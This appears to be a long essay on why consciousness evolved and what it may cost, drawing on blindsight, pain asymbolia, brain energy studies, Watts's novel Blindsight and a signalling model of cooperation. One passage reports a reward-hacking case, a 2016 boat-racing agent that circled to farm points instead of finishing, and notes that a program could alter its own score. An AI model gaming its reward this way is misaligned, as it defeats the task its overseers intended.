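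General alertness, as they call it, came later and lets an animal choose what to attend to. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025), a summary of their work, gives the example of someone who notices smoke during a conversation. By ignoring the conversation and looking for the source, she can learn that smoke comes from fire. Experiments on anaesthetised macaques provide some evidence that alertness is separate from basic arousal. When researchers stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, the monkeys woke up and reacted to sights and painful stimuli, but could not do tasks that needed focused attention. They lost consciousness again as soon as the stimulation stopped.

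Reflexive consciousness, the last of the three, is awareness of one's own mind or someone else's. Newen and Montemayor think it helps with long-term planning and managing a reputation. In one experiment they describe, monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either try to pick it out from four pictures or decline the test. A correct choice earned a large reward, a wrong one nothing, and declining a small reward. The monkeys declined more often after long delays, which suggests they knew when they had forgotten.

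Harnad's objection applies to these abilities too. An unfelt signal from damaged tissue could stop someone using an injured hand, and a mechanism that tracked memory strength could make a monkey decline a test when its memory was weak. Newen and Montemayor accept that survival reactions can happen unconsciously. Their claim that conscious pain leads to more general learning is easier to test, since it predicts that people will learn less from harm they don't consciously feel.

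In *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, Lacalli (2026) accepts that for nearly every proposed function we can imagine an unconscious mechanism that achieves the same results using as much energy. He suggests that vision may be an exception. In his model, small groups of neurons each produce one point of the visual scene, and the position of each group in the brain affects where its point appears. By consciously controlling its gaze, an animal could then pick out important features in a way that no earlier reflex could. But nobody has shown that a group's position affects experience in this way, and an unconscious map of the scene could presumably guide the eyes as well.

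### How far evolutionary history can help

De Weerd and Dung argue that fossils alone can't settle which of these proposals is right. Suppose a theory links consciousness to a certain brain structure, and that structure first appears in fossils 520 million years old. That date isn't evidence for the theory, because the theory was the only reason to think consciousness began then.

Other historical evidence has the same weakness. Fossil skulls can show that part of the brain grew, and stone tools can show that their makers planned ahead. Neither is evidence about consciousness unless we already know which brain regions or skills go with it, and we can only learn that from living people and animals. Stories about past advantages are also easy to invent. Veit doubts that self-consciousness came first, partly because he cannot see what early animals would have gained from it, whereas the psychologist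 Nicholas Humphrey thinks that knowing one's own mind helps an animal predict what others will do. Both accounts are plausible, and we cannot use evolutionary theory to decide between them.

de Weerd and Dung still find several uses for evolution. If two species are both conscious but their common ancestor was not, consciousness evolved separately in each. If it also turned out to do the same job in both, that would be some evidence that the job belongs to consciousness and is not a peculiarity of one lineage. Fossils can help with dates once there is independent evidence about living relatives. Some Cambrian arthropods had brains much like those of modern ones, so if crabs and spiders are conscious, arthropods have probably been conscious for more than 500 million years.

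De Weerd and Dung recommend experiments that compare conscious and unconscious perception as a source of evidence that consciousness has any function. These experiments show what people and animals can no longer do when awareness disappears.

### Sight without awareness

In his Cambridge laboratory, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey named Helen. This area at the back of the brain handles most of the information from the eyes, and a year later she seemed completely blind. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) recalls sitting with her as a student and offering her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and within a week she was touching a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. But when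 she was upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if she were blind again. Her recovered vision probably relied on an evolutionarily older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain, which the operation had left intact.

Weiskrantz then tested a man known as DB, who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation to remove a growth. DB said that he saw nothing in half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess, DB could often say where an object was and what shape it was. This surprised him as much as anyone, and he did not feel that the ability was his.

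Patients with blindsight rarely use visual information from their blind side unless someone asks them to guess. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there. This might mean that experience is what lets people act on what they see.

The philosopher Ned Block pointed out a flaw in this argument in 1995. The patient has no experience of the glass, but he also has no access consciousness of it, since he can't use the information in his reasoning or mention it unprompted. Either lack could explain why he doesn't reach. To separate them, Block imagined a patient with "superblindsight", who has taught himself to guess without prompting and just knows a glass is there without seeing it. This patient would have access without experience, and he would reach for the water.

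Helen may be the closest real case. If she had no visual experience, then an animal can recover much of the everyday use of sight without such experience, though perhaps not its confidence. But she couldn't report what she saw, and she may have recovered some visual experience along with her skills.

Experiments with other monkeys come closer to having the animals report whether they see something. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* describes work by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig, whose monkeys had damage to the visual cortex. The monkeys could locate a light when they had to choose a position, but when they could report that there was no light, they behaved as if they hadn't seen one. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. They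 stopped searching if the cue appeared in the healthy part of their visual field, but if it appeared in the damaged part, they kept looking around the same place, as if unsure that they had found the area.

The philosopher Ian Phillips and others think that people with blindsight see dimly but are reluctant to call it seeing. Whether someone says "I saw nothing" depends on how cautious they are as well as on what they see, and a simple model shows how much difference caution can make.

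Suppose that activity in a patient's visual system varies at random, and that a flash of light raises it by one standard deviation. If an experimenter asks which of two moments contained the flash, the patient can pick the one with more activity and be right about 76% of the time. If she asks whether there was a flash at all, the patient has to decide how much activity counts as one. If he is so cautious that he says yes on only 1% of blank trials, he will also deny seeing about 91% of real flashes. He can therefore guess well while denying most of the flashes, even though he bases both answers on the same faint signal.

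Paul Azzopardi and Cowey tested this explanation in 1997 with another patient, GY. They measured his sensitivity to light in both kinds of task, using a method that corrects for caution. People with normal sight were about equally sensitive in both when the lights were faint, but GY was more sensitive when he had to guess. This is good evidence that blindsight isn't just ordinary dim vision in a cautious person. Blindsight could still be an abnormal kind of conscious vision that patients find hard to describe.

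*Amygdala Response to Emotional Stimuli without Awareness* offers a different reason to think that unconscious perception is not just weak conscious perception. People tend to react faster and more strongly to emotional images when they are unaware of them, whereas a weaker version of normal sight should produce weaker reactions. This may be true only of emotional images, which have their own routes through the brain.

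Even if blindsight is entirely unconscious, the evidence from it has the same weakness as the evidence from seizures, because the damage that removes the experience also removes a large area of cortex and everything that area did.

### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but do not mind it. The nerves that detect injury usually still work, and they can tell where they are hurt. But they show no distress, do not ask for the pain to stop and make little effort to protect themselves, even when they risk lasting injury. The usual cause is damage to areas deep in the brain that process emotion. Surgeons have produced a similar indifference by cutting into one of these areas, the anterior cingulate cortex, to relieve chronic pain.

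Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that detecting damage is not enough to protect the body, and that pain is useful because it feels bad. The patients' behaviour fits this well, since they no longer find pain unpleasant and so have lost the motive to avoid harm.

Pain asymbolia is also a problem for the view that experience alone is protective. These patients are conscious, and they say they feel something when a needle goes in. The feeling does little to protect them because it has no valence, or at least none that motivates them. The condition therefore separates valence from sensation, but it doesn't separate felt valence from an unfelt signal that something is bad, because the brain damage would destroy both.

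The same difficulty arises with people born unable to feel pain. These people tend to die young, as Newen and Montemayor mention, and doctors often find injuries they never noticed. In many cases, however, the nerves that detect damage never developed or cannot send their signals, so the brain receives no information about the injury. A robot with broken damage sensors would have similar problems, whether or not it could feel.

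### Learning from cues that go unnoticed

Learning experiments avoid some of these problems because they can use people with healthy brains. In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire played two sounds to volunteers watching a silent film, one of which came before a puff of air to the eye. They tested whether the volunteers would start to blink at that sound and not at the other. In delay conditioning, the sound lasted until the puff, while in trace conditioning there was a silent gap of half a second or a second between them.

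Clark and Squire then asked the volunteers what they had noticed. In trace conditioning, only those who had realised which sound came before the puff learned to blink at it. In delay conditioning, people learned whether or not they had realised this. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories of events, learned in delay but not trace conditioning.

The result is less direct evidence that bridging a gap in time requires consciousness than people often assume. All the volunteers heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but only some knew how the two were related, and that knowledge is closer to access consciousness than to experience. The patients also heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but this was not enough for them to learn across the gap. In later experiments by Peter Lovibond and colleagues, people who did not notice the relationship failed to learn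 it even in delay conditioning, which casts doubt on the contrast between the two kinds of conditioning.

Birch and colleagues make a prediction more directly about experience. If people are unaware of the cue itself, they should be unable to do any of the five things that make up unlimited associative learning, although simpler learning may survive. It does seem to. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments in which people learned to fear things they had not consciously perceived.

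Learning which actions bring rewards appears to be harder. A team led by Mathias Pessiglione reported in 2008 that people could learn which symbols predicted winning or losing money even when the symbols appeared too briefly to see. When Lina Skora and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original method, they again found apparent learning, but they could not be sure that everyone had been unaware of the symbols. The learning disappeared when they adjusted the display for each person and checked awareness on every trial.

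Moncoucy and colleagues take Skora's experiments as strong evidence that even such simple learning requires consciousness in humans. Results from monkeys with damaged visual cortex suggest the opposite. A cue in the affected part of their visual field still helped them learn where the hidden area was, even though they kept searching as if they hadn't seen the cue. The monkeys may have dimly seen it, or blindsight may leave a stronger unconscious signal than a symbol that is shown briefly and then covered by a pattern.

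That second possibility matters for all experiments that keep things out of people's awareness. The usual methods make an image brief, faint or hard to process, so they weaken the signal in the brain as well as removing the experience. When people fail to learn, the cause may be the weak signal rather than the lack of experience.

### What people can do with things they do not see

In 2012, a team led by Asael Sklar reported evidence that people could read and do arithmetic unconsciously. They showed sentences to one eye while flashing bright patterns to the other, which kept the sentences out of awareness for a while. Odd sentences, such as one about ironing coffee, seemed to reach awareness sooner than ordinary ones, as if people had understood them before consciously seeing them. In 2018, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues tried to repeat and extend this finding in ten large experiments. They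 found no sign that people understood phrases, or even single words, without awareness, though simple visual features such as sentence length did affect how soon sentences reached awareness.

*Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* reports a more limited ability. People shown images hidden in a similar way could identify the hidden information as relevant to a task but could not prioritize it in working memory, the short-term store used for thinking something through.

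Researchers also dispute smaller claims, such as whether unconscious information can guide attention. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (2026) reports that people detected a target faster when it appeared to the same eye as an earlier cue. People usually cannot tell which eye has seen something, so the researchers inferred that unconscious information had guided attention. Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke ‘unconscious attention’ to explain the perceptual advantage*, replies that the cue may have briefly strengthened that eye's signals, which would explain the result without a shift of attention.

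On the whole, these failures make it more likely that people need awareness to combine pieces of information into something new, and less likely that unconscious processes do the difficult work while the conscious mind plays no part. But the same failures would occur if the brain needed a strong, widely shared signal for difficult work, and experience happened to accompany that signal.

One design avoids part of this problem by testing whether seen and unseen cues have opposite effects. If an unseen cue's effect were just a weaker version of a seen cue's, both would push behaviour in the same direction. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* describes a test of this kind that Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues gave to rhesus monkeys in 2021. A monkey had to look at a target on the left or right of a screen. Just before the target appeared, a square flashed on the opposite side for either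 17 or 400 milliseconds.

When the cue was shown for longer, the monkeys learned to expect the target on the opposite side, and they looked at the target faster than when there was no cue. When the cue was shown only briefly, it drew their attention and they were slower to look at the target. People also look faster when they are aware of the cue and slower when they are not. Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like people, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

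The reversal is hard to explain as one effect at two strengths, so it probably involves two processes, though it is possible that neither depends on experience. The long cue lasted more than twenty times as long as the short one, which gave the monkeys much more time to override a reflex and apply a rule. If the rule needs a few hundred milliseconds of input, an animal that felt nothing would produce the same results.

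A fairer comparison would keep performance the same and change only awareness. In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham showed people a shape followed by a second image that interfered with it. They found two timings at which people identified the shape equally well but reported consciously seeing it more often at one than at the other. Researchers can use this method to test whether the extra awareness helps with anything else, such as remembering the shape or planning around it. However, part of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, was also more active at the timing that produced more awareness, so any extra ability could come from that activity whether or not experience contributes to it.

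## What consciousness may cost

Even if consciousness helps an animal, its disadvantages could outweigh the benefits. People who suspect this say that consciousness uses a lot of energy, slows decisions and interferes with skills that work better without it. Feelings may also lead animals to pursue pleasures that don't help them survive.

### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy. According to *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*, 80–90% of that energy supports activity that continues when a person is doing nothing. A specific task adds 10% at most.

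Anaesthesia cuts the brain's energy consumption by about 45%, according to *Baseline brain energy supports the state of consciousness* (2009), by the biophysicist Robert Shulman and colleagues. If experience accounted for that whole difference, it would use 9–11% of the body's energy, and a rival that did the same things without feeling could live on about a tenth less food. The economists Bidner and Francois interpret the figures roughly this way in *The Evolution of Consciousness*. They call consciousness "definitely" costly and cite Shulman's estimates of the energy it uses.

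But an anaesthetised person has lost much more than experience. She can't follow a conversation, plan her evening or move out of the way of a falling lamp. Shulman's team counted people and animals as conscious if they responded meaningfully to stimuli, so the 45% is the difference between a responsive brain and an unresponsive one. The waking brain uses most of its energy for signalling between neurons, largely through the chemical glutamate. In *Glutamatergic function in the resting awake human brain*, Hyder, Fulbright and colleagues (2013) studied this signalling in people at rest. As far as anyone knows, a brain that did the same signalling without feeling anything would need the same energy.

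*Stimulated changes in localized cerebral energy consumption under anesthesia* (Shulman, Rothman and Hyder, 1999) reports that stimulating the senses of anaesthetised rats and cats raised glucose use in the relevant part of the brain by 50–250%, to about the same level as in stimulated animals that were awake. If the anaesthetised animals felt nothing, that part of the brain used about as much energy without experience as with it.

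Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, scanned 131 patients with brain injuries. In patients who were awake but showed no sign of awareness, the cortex used on average 38% of the normal amount of glucose. The average was 56% in minimally conscious patients, who showed limited signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. A threshold of 42% sorted 88% of these patients into the correct group. Eleven of the unresponsive patients were above the threshold, and a year later eight had regained consciousness and three had died.

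Stender and colleagues describe this level of energy use as necessary but not sufficient for awareness, and say that their data can't show that one causes the other. The threshold also doesn't show how much energy awareness itself uses, just as a laptop shutting down when its battery falls below 5% doesn't mean that its screen uses 5% of the battery. Below the threshold, the patients' brains could sustain neither awareness nor much else.

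Minimally conscious patients have some awareness at 56% of normal energy use, while people under anaesthesia, at about 55%, presumably have none. The two figures come from different methods, so the match may be a coincidence, but they give little reason to think that a given amount of energy corresponds to a given amount of experience.

*The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell, 2008) comes closest to estimating how much energy a single experience uses. It used recordings from monkeys that watched moving dots on a screen. Neurons in an area that analyses motion fired about 20 times a second when the dots moved at random, and an average of 21.4 times a second when just enough dots moved together for the monkey to notice a direction. Neurons also use energy for things other than firing, so this 7% increase in firing raised local energy use by 3.5–5.3%.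 Noticing that two vibrations on the skin differed took less than 0.5% more energy. When a series of tones separated into two streams, which people hear as two tunes instead of one, energy use fell by 4–6%.

These numbers are small, but the monkeys could see the dots in both conditions, so Schölvinck and colleagues estimated only the extra energy needed to notice one more feature of a scene an animal already consciously sees. Having any experience at all could take more energy than that, or none. Even recent work such as *A systems-level energetic framework for conscious processing* treats a link between the brain's energy use and conscious processing as a hypothesis.

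### Speed and capacity

People can't do two sums at once, although they can hum while walking. Psychologists have measured this limit by giving people two easy tasks in quick succession, such as pressing a key when they hear a tone and then naming a letter. If the letter appears almost immediately after the tone, people take longer to name it, apparently because the brain has to finish choosing the first response before choosing the second.

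Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits of information per second in whatever they do. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Finger speed might limit typing, so Zheng and Meister also consider people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected his for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second.

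The senses collect roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested and puts this slow stage at tens of bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28–45 for reading, but a factor of four hardly matters beside a factor of 100 million. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more serious objection, telling The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and let them recover from a stumble, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He accepted, however, that conscious tasks involve very little information.

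The estimate behind that contrast measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. It does not show why people are slow, so the contrast may favour unconscious agents less than it seems to. A machine that felt nothing would also score 10 bits per second if it typed the same text at the same speed.

The bottleneck may limit access consciousness and not experience. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could name only about four of the twelve, though many said they had seen them all. When a tone sounded just after the letters vanished to tell them which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in any row. Ned Block takes this as evidence that people experience more than they can report. If he is right, the bottleneck lies between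 experience and report. Zheng and Meister think the impression of a richly detailed scene is an illusion, because vision loses colour and detail a few degrees from the centre of gaze. But even if people experience no more than they can report, the bottleneck might limit experience rather than result from it.

A limited energy supply could be the cause instead. Bruckmaier, Tachtsidis and colleagues (2020), in *Attention and Capacity Limits in Perception*, propose that the brain's total energy supply stays constant however hard it works, so processing one thing more thoroughly leaves less energy for everything else. This limit would also apply to an unfeeling brain with the same energy supply.

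A slow process also does limited harm if faster ones can bypass it. In the hot stove example, people pull their hands away before they feel pain. Slowness is a disadvantage when a conscious decision delays a response the animal could have made without it, but it matters less when there is time to think.

### Skills that get worse under attention

The narrator of the novel *Blindsight* remarks that the surest way for a pianist to ruin a performance is to be aware of what the fingers are doing. Psychologists have found some evidence for this.

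In 2002 Sian Beilock and colleagues asked footballers to dribble a ball through a line of cones. In one condition, the players kept track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. In another, they listened for a particular word in a list. Experienced players using their better foot were slower when they attended to the foot than when they listened for the word. Novices showed the opposite pattern, and so did experienced players using their weaker foot. Attention to the movement seems to help people while they are learning a skill and hinder them once it has become automatic.

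This is a real cost, but it comes from attending to the wrong thing. The players who listened for a word were as conscious as the others. They heard the words, saw the cones and presumably felt the ball, so the experiment isn't evidence that players would dribble better if they felt nothing. The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, doubts that even attention to movement always harms performance. She argues that experts often think about what they are doing, and that experiments like this one make them monitor details they would normally ignore.

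Watts also argues in his notes that even if conscious and unconscious processes were equally efficient, awareness of sensations from inside the body would distract an animal from threats and opportunities around it. A gazelle with a stomach ache may well be slower to notice a lion. However, an unfelt warning signal could distract the gazelle just as much if it took priority over other signals, and a warning that never took priority would be of little use.

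### Pleasures that come apart from fitness

Feelings could also be a disadvantage because of what they make animals want. Moncoucy and colleagues say that people seek pleasant experiences for their own sake. If so, pleasure can lead them away from what helps them survive and breed. The pleasure of sweetness once led our ancestors to scarce sources of energy. Now that sugar is cheap, the same pleasure leads people to eat more of it than is good for them, sometimes to the point of addiction. Some people also risk their lives for a thrill, for example by jumping off cliffs with parachutes.

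Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe consciousness as a runaway process that has partly freed people and other animals from the demands of evolution.

This weakness comes from following an imperfect signal, so an agent would not escape it merely by lacking feeling. Suppose an animal always chooses the food with the strongest signal. In the wild, ripe fruit has a signal of 5 and is worth 5 to the animal's fitness, and everything else scores lower on both. Then sweets become available, with a signal of 9 and a worth of −2. An agent following the same rule would choose the sweets whether the 9 was a felt pleasure or only a number in a computer's memory.

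Programs that learn from rewards do make this mistake. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained one to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

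An agent can even pursue its reward signal directly. In the 1960s, experimenters gave hungry rats a short time each day when they could press one lever for food or another to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. Some kept choosing the stimulation and starved. Watts uses rats like these to illustrate the danger of pleasure, but a program that could alter its own score would have the same incentive.

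Moncoucy and colleagues argue that a simple learning program does not care about its reward the way a person cares about pleasure. This difference matters a great deal to the person, but natural selection acts only on what an agent does. An unfeeling agent could avoid the fault if its signal were more accurate, or if someone corrected the signal soon after it went wrong. Neither advantage comes from the lack of feeling, and an agent whose feelings were easier to correct would have them too.

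Pleasures that no longer promote fitness can later become beneficial. Moncoucy and colleagues point out that people may have made music because they enjoyed it and only later gained socially from it. Wanting experiences for their own sake might lead animals to try things that turn out to be useful, though how often this happens is unclear.

### The argument of *Blindsight*

The boldest case that consciousness isn't worth its costs comes from Watts, in *Blindsight*, which he published in 2006. A human crew at the edge of the solar system meets aliens called scramblers, which are far more intelligent than people but aren't conscious. Characters and narrator make the case in fragments, which fit together roughly like this:

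1. A mind can be highly intelligent without being conscious.
2. Consciousness uses energy and time, and distracts the mind that has it.
3. It does nothing that an unconscious mind couldn't do as well for less.
4. When two equally capable kinds of mind compete for the same resources, the cheaper kind wins.
5. Humans have never met such a competitor.

It follows that consciousness has survived on Earth only for lack of competition, and would disappear once the competition arrived.

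The fourth premise, the calculation about a 1% disadvantage, is sound on the same assumptions. The fifth is a reply to the obvious objection, raised by a linguist in the crew, that natural selection would have removed consciousness if it were so harmful. The ship's commander says that a trait only has to beat the alternatives, and compares humans to "flightless birds on a remote island". Like Watts's example of the dodo, this is a fair reply, but it isn't evidence that consciousness is harmful, because a bird that has never met a rival might still win.

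The case therefore depends on the first three premises. To support the first, the novel offers the scramblers, but their intelligence and lack of consciousness are both stipulated. The novel also mentions software that plays chess and drives cars, but such programs, like Claudia, show at most that some intelligent behaviour doesn't require consciousness.

For the second, Watts's notes cite an experiment in which fruit flies bred to learn well competed less well than ordinary flies when food was scarce. This is good evidence that learning ability has a disadvantage. Watts concedes that the experiment is about intelligence, which his book treats as separate from consciousness, but he thinks it is relevant because both use a lot of energy. This assumes that consciousness uses a lot of energy, which is what he needed to show.

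The third premise has the least support. In a 2006 study that Watts cites, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people twelve facts about each of four cars. Those who then solved anagrams for four minutes chose the best car more often than those who spent the time thinking about their choice. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people and combined the results of earlier studies. They found no reliable advantage for people who had been distracted. This finding and the failure to replicate the experiments on unconscious reading make the third premise less plausible than when Watts was writing.

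He also relies on a medical case in which a man has lost all sense of where his limbs are and has to watch every step. The novel presents this as the best that consciousness can do on its own. A real patient, Ian Waterman, lost this sense at 19 and taught himself to walk again by watching his body and concentrating. Walking this way is slow and exhausting, so the case shows how much people rely on unconscious control. But it also shows that conscious attention can help when that control fails, which counts against the third premise.

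Much of the novel's argument is about self-awareness, the "I" that models its own thinking and obsesses over itself, rather than experience. One scrambler, asked to list the objects in front of it, leaves out the scrambler, and the crew take this as a sign that it isn't aware of itself. Watts also observes that orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors more reliably than chimpanzees do, although chimpanzees have larger brains for their size. He wonders whether consciousness is a phase that cleverer animals grow out of, though he doubts the pattern is real and admits that humans don't fit it. Freethink's *Is your mind just a parasite on your physical body?* rejects the novel's conclusion but also conflates self-awareness with experience, describing the self-awareness we associate with consciousness as a possible "energy-hogging add-on".

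A chimpanzee that doesn't recognise its reflection can presumably still feel pain. A newborn baby may feel hungry without having any idea of itself as a person. If self-reflection takes a lot of time and resources, competition might favour agents that do less of it, but those agents could still have a full range of sensations and emotions. Predicting a world in which nobody feels anything would also require showing that ordinary experience is wasteful. Watts calls the book a thought experiment.

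### How cavefish lost their eyes

Animals do lose traits that take a lot of energy to maintain. The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, lives in rivers and dark caves. The two forms are closely related enough to interbreed, but the river fish have eyes and many of the cave populations have none.

In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues measured how much oxygen the eyes and brain tissue of tetras consumed. They estimated that vision accounts for about 15% of the resting energy use of a one-gram fish, and about 5% in larger fish. Food is often scarce in caves, so saving this much energy could easily decide whether a young fish survives.

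The energy that eyes use does not by itself explain why cavefish lost them. River fish use as much energy on sight but have kept their eyes because they need them to find food and avoid predators, while eyes are useless in total darkness.

The fish can also lose their eyes without losing much else. A cavefish embryo begins to grow eyes, but the lens dies and the rest of the eye then degenerates. When Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and William Jeffery transplanted a lens from a river fish into a cavefish embryo in 2000, the embryo grew a large eye. So a change as small as the death of the lens can remove the eye and leave a fish that swims, feeds and breeds. But some of the genetic changes that harm the eyes also seem to increase the number of taste buds, and selection may have favoured those changes partly for that reason.

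Competition would remove consciousness in the same way only if similar conditions held. Nobody has measured any energy that an animal would save by lacking consciousness. Moran's team could test the fish's eyes separately, but consciousness has no known organ to remove and test. Mikhalevich's caution about the lack of independent evidence applies both to the energy consciousness might use and to the possibility that it takes the place of something else valuable.

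We also don't know where consciousness would be useless. If it helps animals deal with unfamiliar situations, as much of the evidence on learning suggests, it would be useless in a life with no surprises. Adult sea squirts come close to living that way. The larva swims about looking for somewhere to settle, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks down most of its nervous system. If the larva feels anything, which nobody knows, the adult may well have lost that capacity, but it has also lost the ability to swim. Sea squirts are therefore a poor example of the agents this report is concerned with, which would stop feeling and remain just as capable.

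That would require animals to be able to lose experience without losing abilities, as cavefish lost their eyes but can still swim. No one has identified an animal that lacks experience but otherwise functions normally, and it isn't clear how anyone would recognise one. If no such animals can arise, selection can't favour them, however much energy or other resources consciousness uses. If they can, consciousness might disappear even if it uses none. Cavefish have also lost most of their colour, and genetic studies suggest that this was at least partly because mutations that damaged their pigment did no harm in the dark. Experience could be lost in the same way if it used no resources but had no benefit.

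## A model in which consciousness helps cooperators find each other

Conscious experience might help an animal deal with others even if it does nothing for an animal living alone. Humphrey has proposed one way this could work. Bidner and Francois (2025), in *Why Are We Conscious?*, propose another as a mathematical model, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

### A self that matters to itself

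Humphrey starts from blindsight patients like DB, who don't feel that their ability to see belongs to them. If all the other senses were like that too, Humphrey thinks, a person would have no sense of self. So in his account, when animals first felt sensations, they began to matter to themselves in a new way. They then came to see that others of their species probably had selves too, and could work out what the others felt by imagining themselves in their place. A monkey that knows what hunger feels like could guess what a hungry rival will do.

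On this account, feeling is useful only to animals with a certain way of life. Humphrey suspects feeling began with warm-blooded animals, about 200 million years ago. Steady body heat made mammals and birds more independent of their surroundings. It also nearly tripled the speed of their nerve signals, which he thinks made the feedback loops behind experience more likely. Octopuses are intelligent, but he sees no sign that they seek out sensations for pleasure or think of others as having selves. He expects that if someone engineered an octopus to have experiences, those experiences would hardly affect its survival and the genes for them would soon disappear.

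One of Humphrey's own cases, a patient known as TN, complicates the argument from blindsight. TN lost his visual cortex on both sides after two strokes and says he has no visual sensations. He can still walk through a room full of obstacles and identify colours, and he comments on what is in front of him without being asked. He is much like the patient with "superblindsight" that Block imagined. If TN really has no visual sensations, people can know what they are seeing, and talk about it freely, without feeling it. But he still hears and feels touch, so his case can't show whether a self would survive the loss of all sensation.

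Imagining oneself in another's place may not require feeling. A chess program predicts its opponent's move by working out what it would play from the other side of the board. Understanding others also doesn't guarantee respect for them, although Humphrey expects it to. A confidence trickster has to understand his victims, so they need to know whether he will cheat them, not just whether he understands them.

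### The difficulty of advertising honesty

Suppose two hunters go after a large animal. Both eat if they succeed, but each would do better by hanging back while the other takes the risks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Ants mostly avoid the problem by cooperating with relatives. People often solve it by dealing with the same partners repeatedly and punishing cheats. Other models of how cooperative preferences evolve often rely on kinship or visible signs of character. Bidner and Francois instead ask how natural cooperators could find each other without kinship, repeated dealings or punishment.

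A simple badge would not help cooperators find each other for long. Richard Dawkins imagined a mutation that gave cooperators green beards. They could then recognise each other, pair up and prosper, but only until another mutation gave defectors green beards too. A peacock's tail is a more reliable signal because a weak bird can't carry a large one. A reliable signal of honesty would likewise have to be harder for a defector to send than for a cooperator.

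Bidner and Francois think describing one's inner life is such a signal. A generally honest accountant who has altered a company's tax figures might sleep badly and feel his heart race at his desk, and he could describe this from memory. A defector who felt none of it would have to work out what to say, and would need convincing answers when a real cooperator asked further questions.

### How the model works

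The model has five steps:

1. Each agent is a cooperator or a defector. It also has a level of consciousness, *q*, which is the number of different experiences it can have. Agents at level 0 have none. At level 1, some brain states come with the agent's only experience and the rest come with nothing.
2. An agent's brain state causes both its behaviour and the experience that goes with it. The experience does not make anyone a better hunter. But cooperators and defectors have different experiences in at least some situations, because their brains respond differently.
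3. Agents describe their inner lives and pair at random with someone who gives the same kind of description. Defectors can pose as cooperators, at a cost that rises with *q* because a richer inner life takes more work to imitate.
4. Having experiences also has a biological cost, which rises with *q* too.
5. Fitter types become more common. At each level, the shares of cooperators and defectors change until they settle. The population then moves up a level only if agents at the next level do better.

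If *p* is the chance that an agent's partner is a cooperator, then

fitness = *p* × (payoff with a cooperator) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff with a defector) − faking cost − biological cost.

Only defectors who fake pay the faking cost.

In Bidner and Francois's model, an experience has no effect on the behaviour it accompanies, but it gives the agent something to describe later. This is not quite epiphenomenalism, because they accept that an experience must affect something else if selection is to favour it.

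### A worked example

In this example, a cooperator gets a payoff of 4 with another cooperator and 0 with a defector, while a defector gets 7 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector. Faking reduces a player's payoff by 2 + 0.25(*q* − 1), and the biological cost is 0.2 + 0.1(*q* − 1).

Unconscious agents have no inner lives to describe, so they pair at random. Defectors do better whoever their partners are, so cooperators die out and everyone ends up with a payoff of 1.

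At level 1, faking lowers an agent's payoff by 2. If 60% of agents are cooperators, a cooperator gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, while a faker gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 − 2 = 2.6, so fakers spread. If only 40% are cooperators, cooperators get 1.6 and fakers get 1.4, so cooperators spread. The population settles at 50% cooperators, where both get 2. Subtracting the biological cost leaves 1.8, which is 0.8 more than unconscious agents get.

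Each further level makes faking dearer, which allows a larger share of cooperators to survive.

| Level | Faking cost | Share of cooperators | Payoff before biological cost | Biological cost | Net gain over unconscious agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 62.5% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 75% | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 87.5% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
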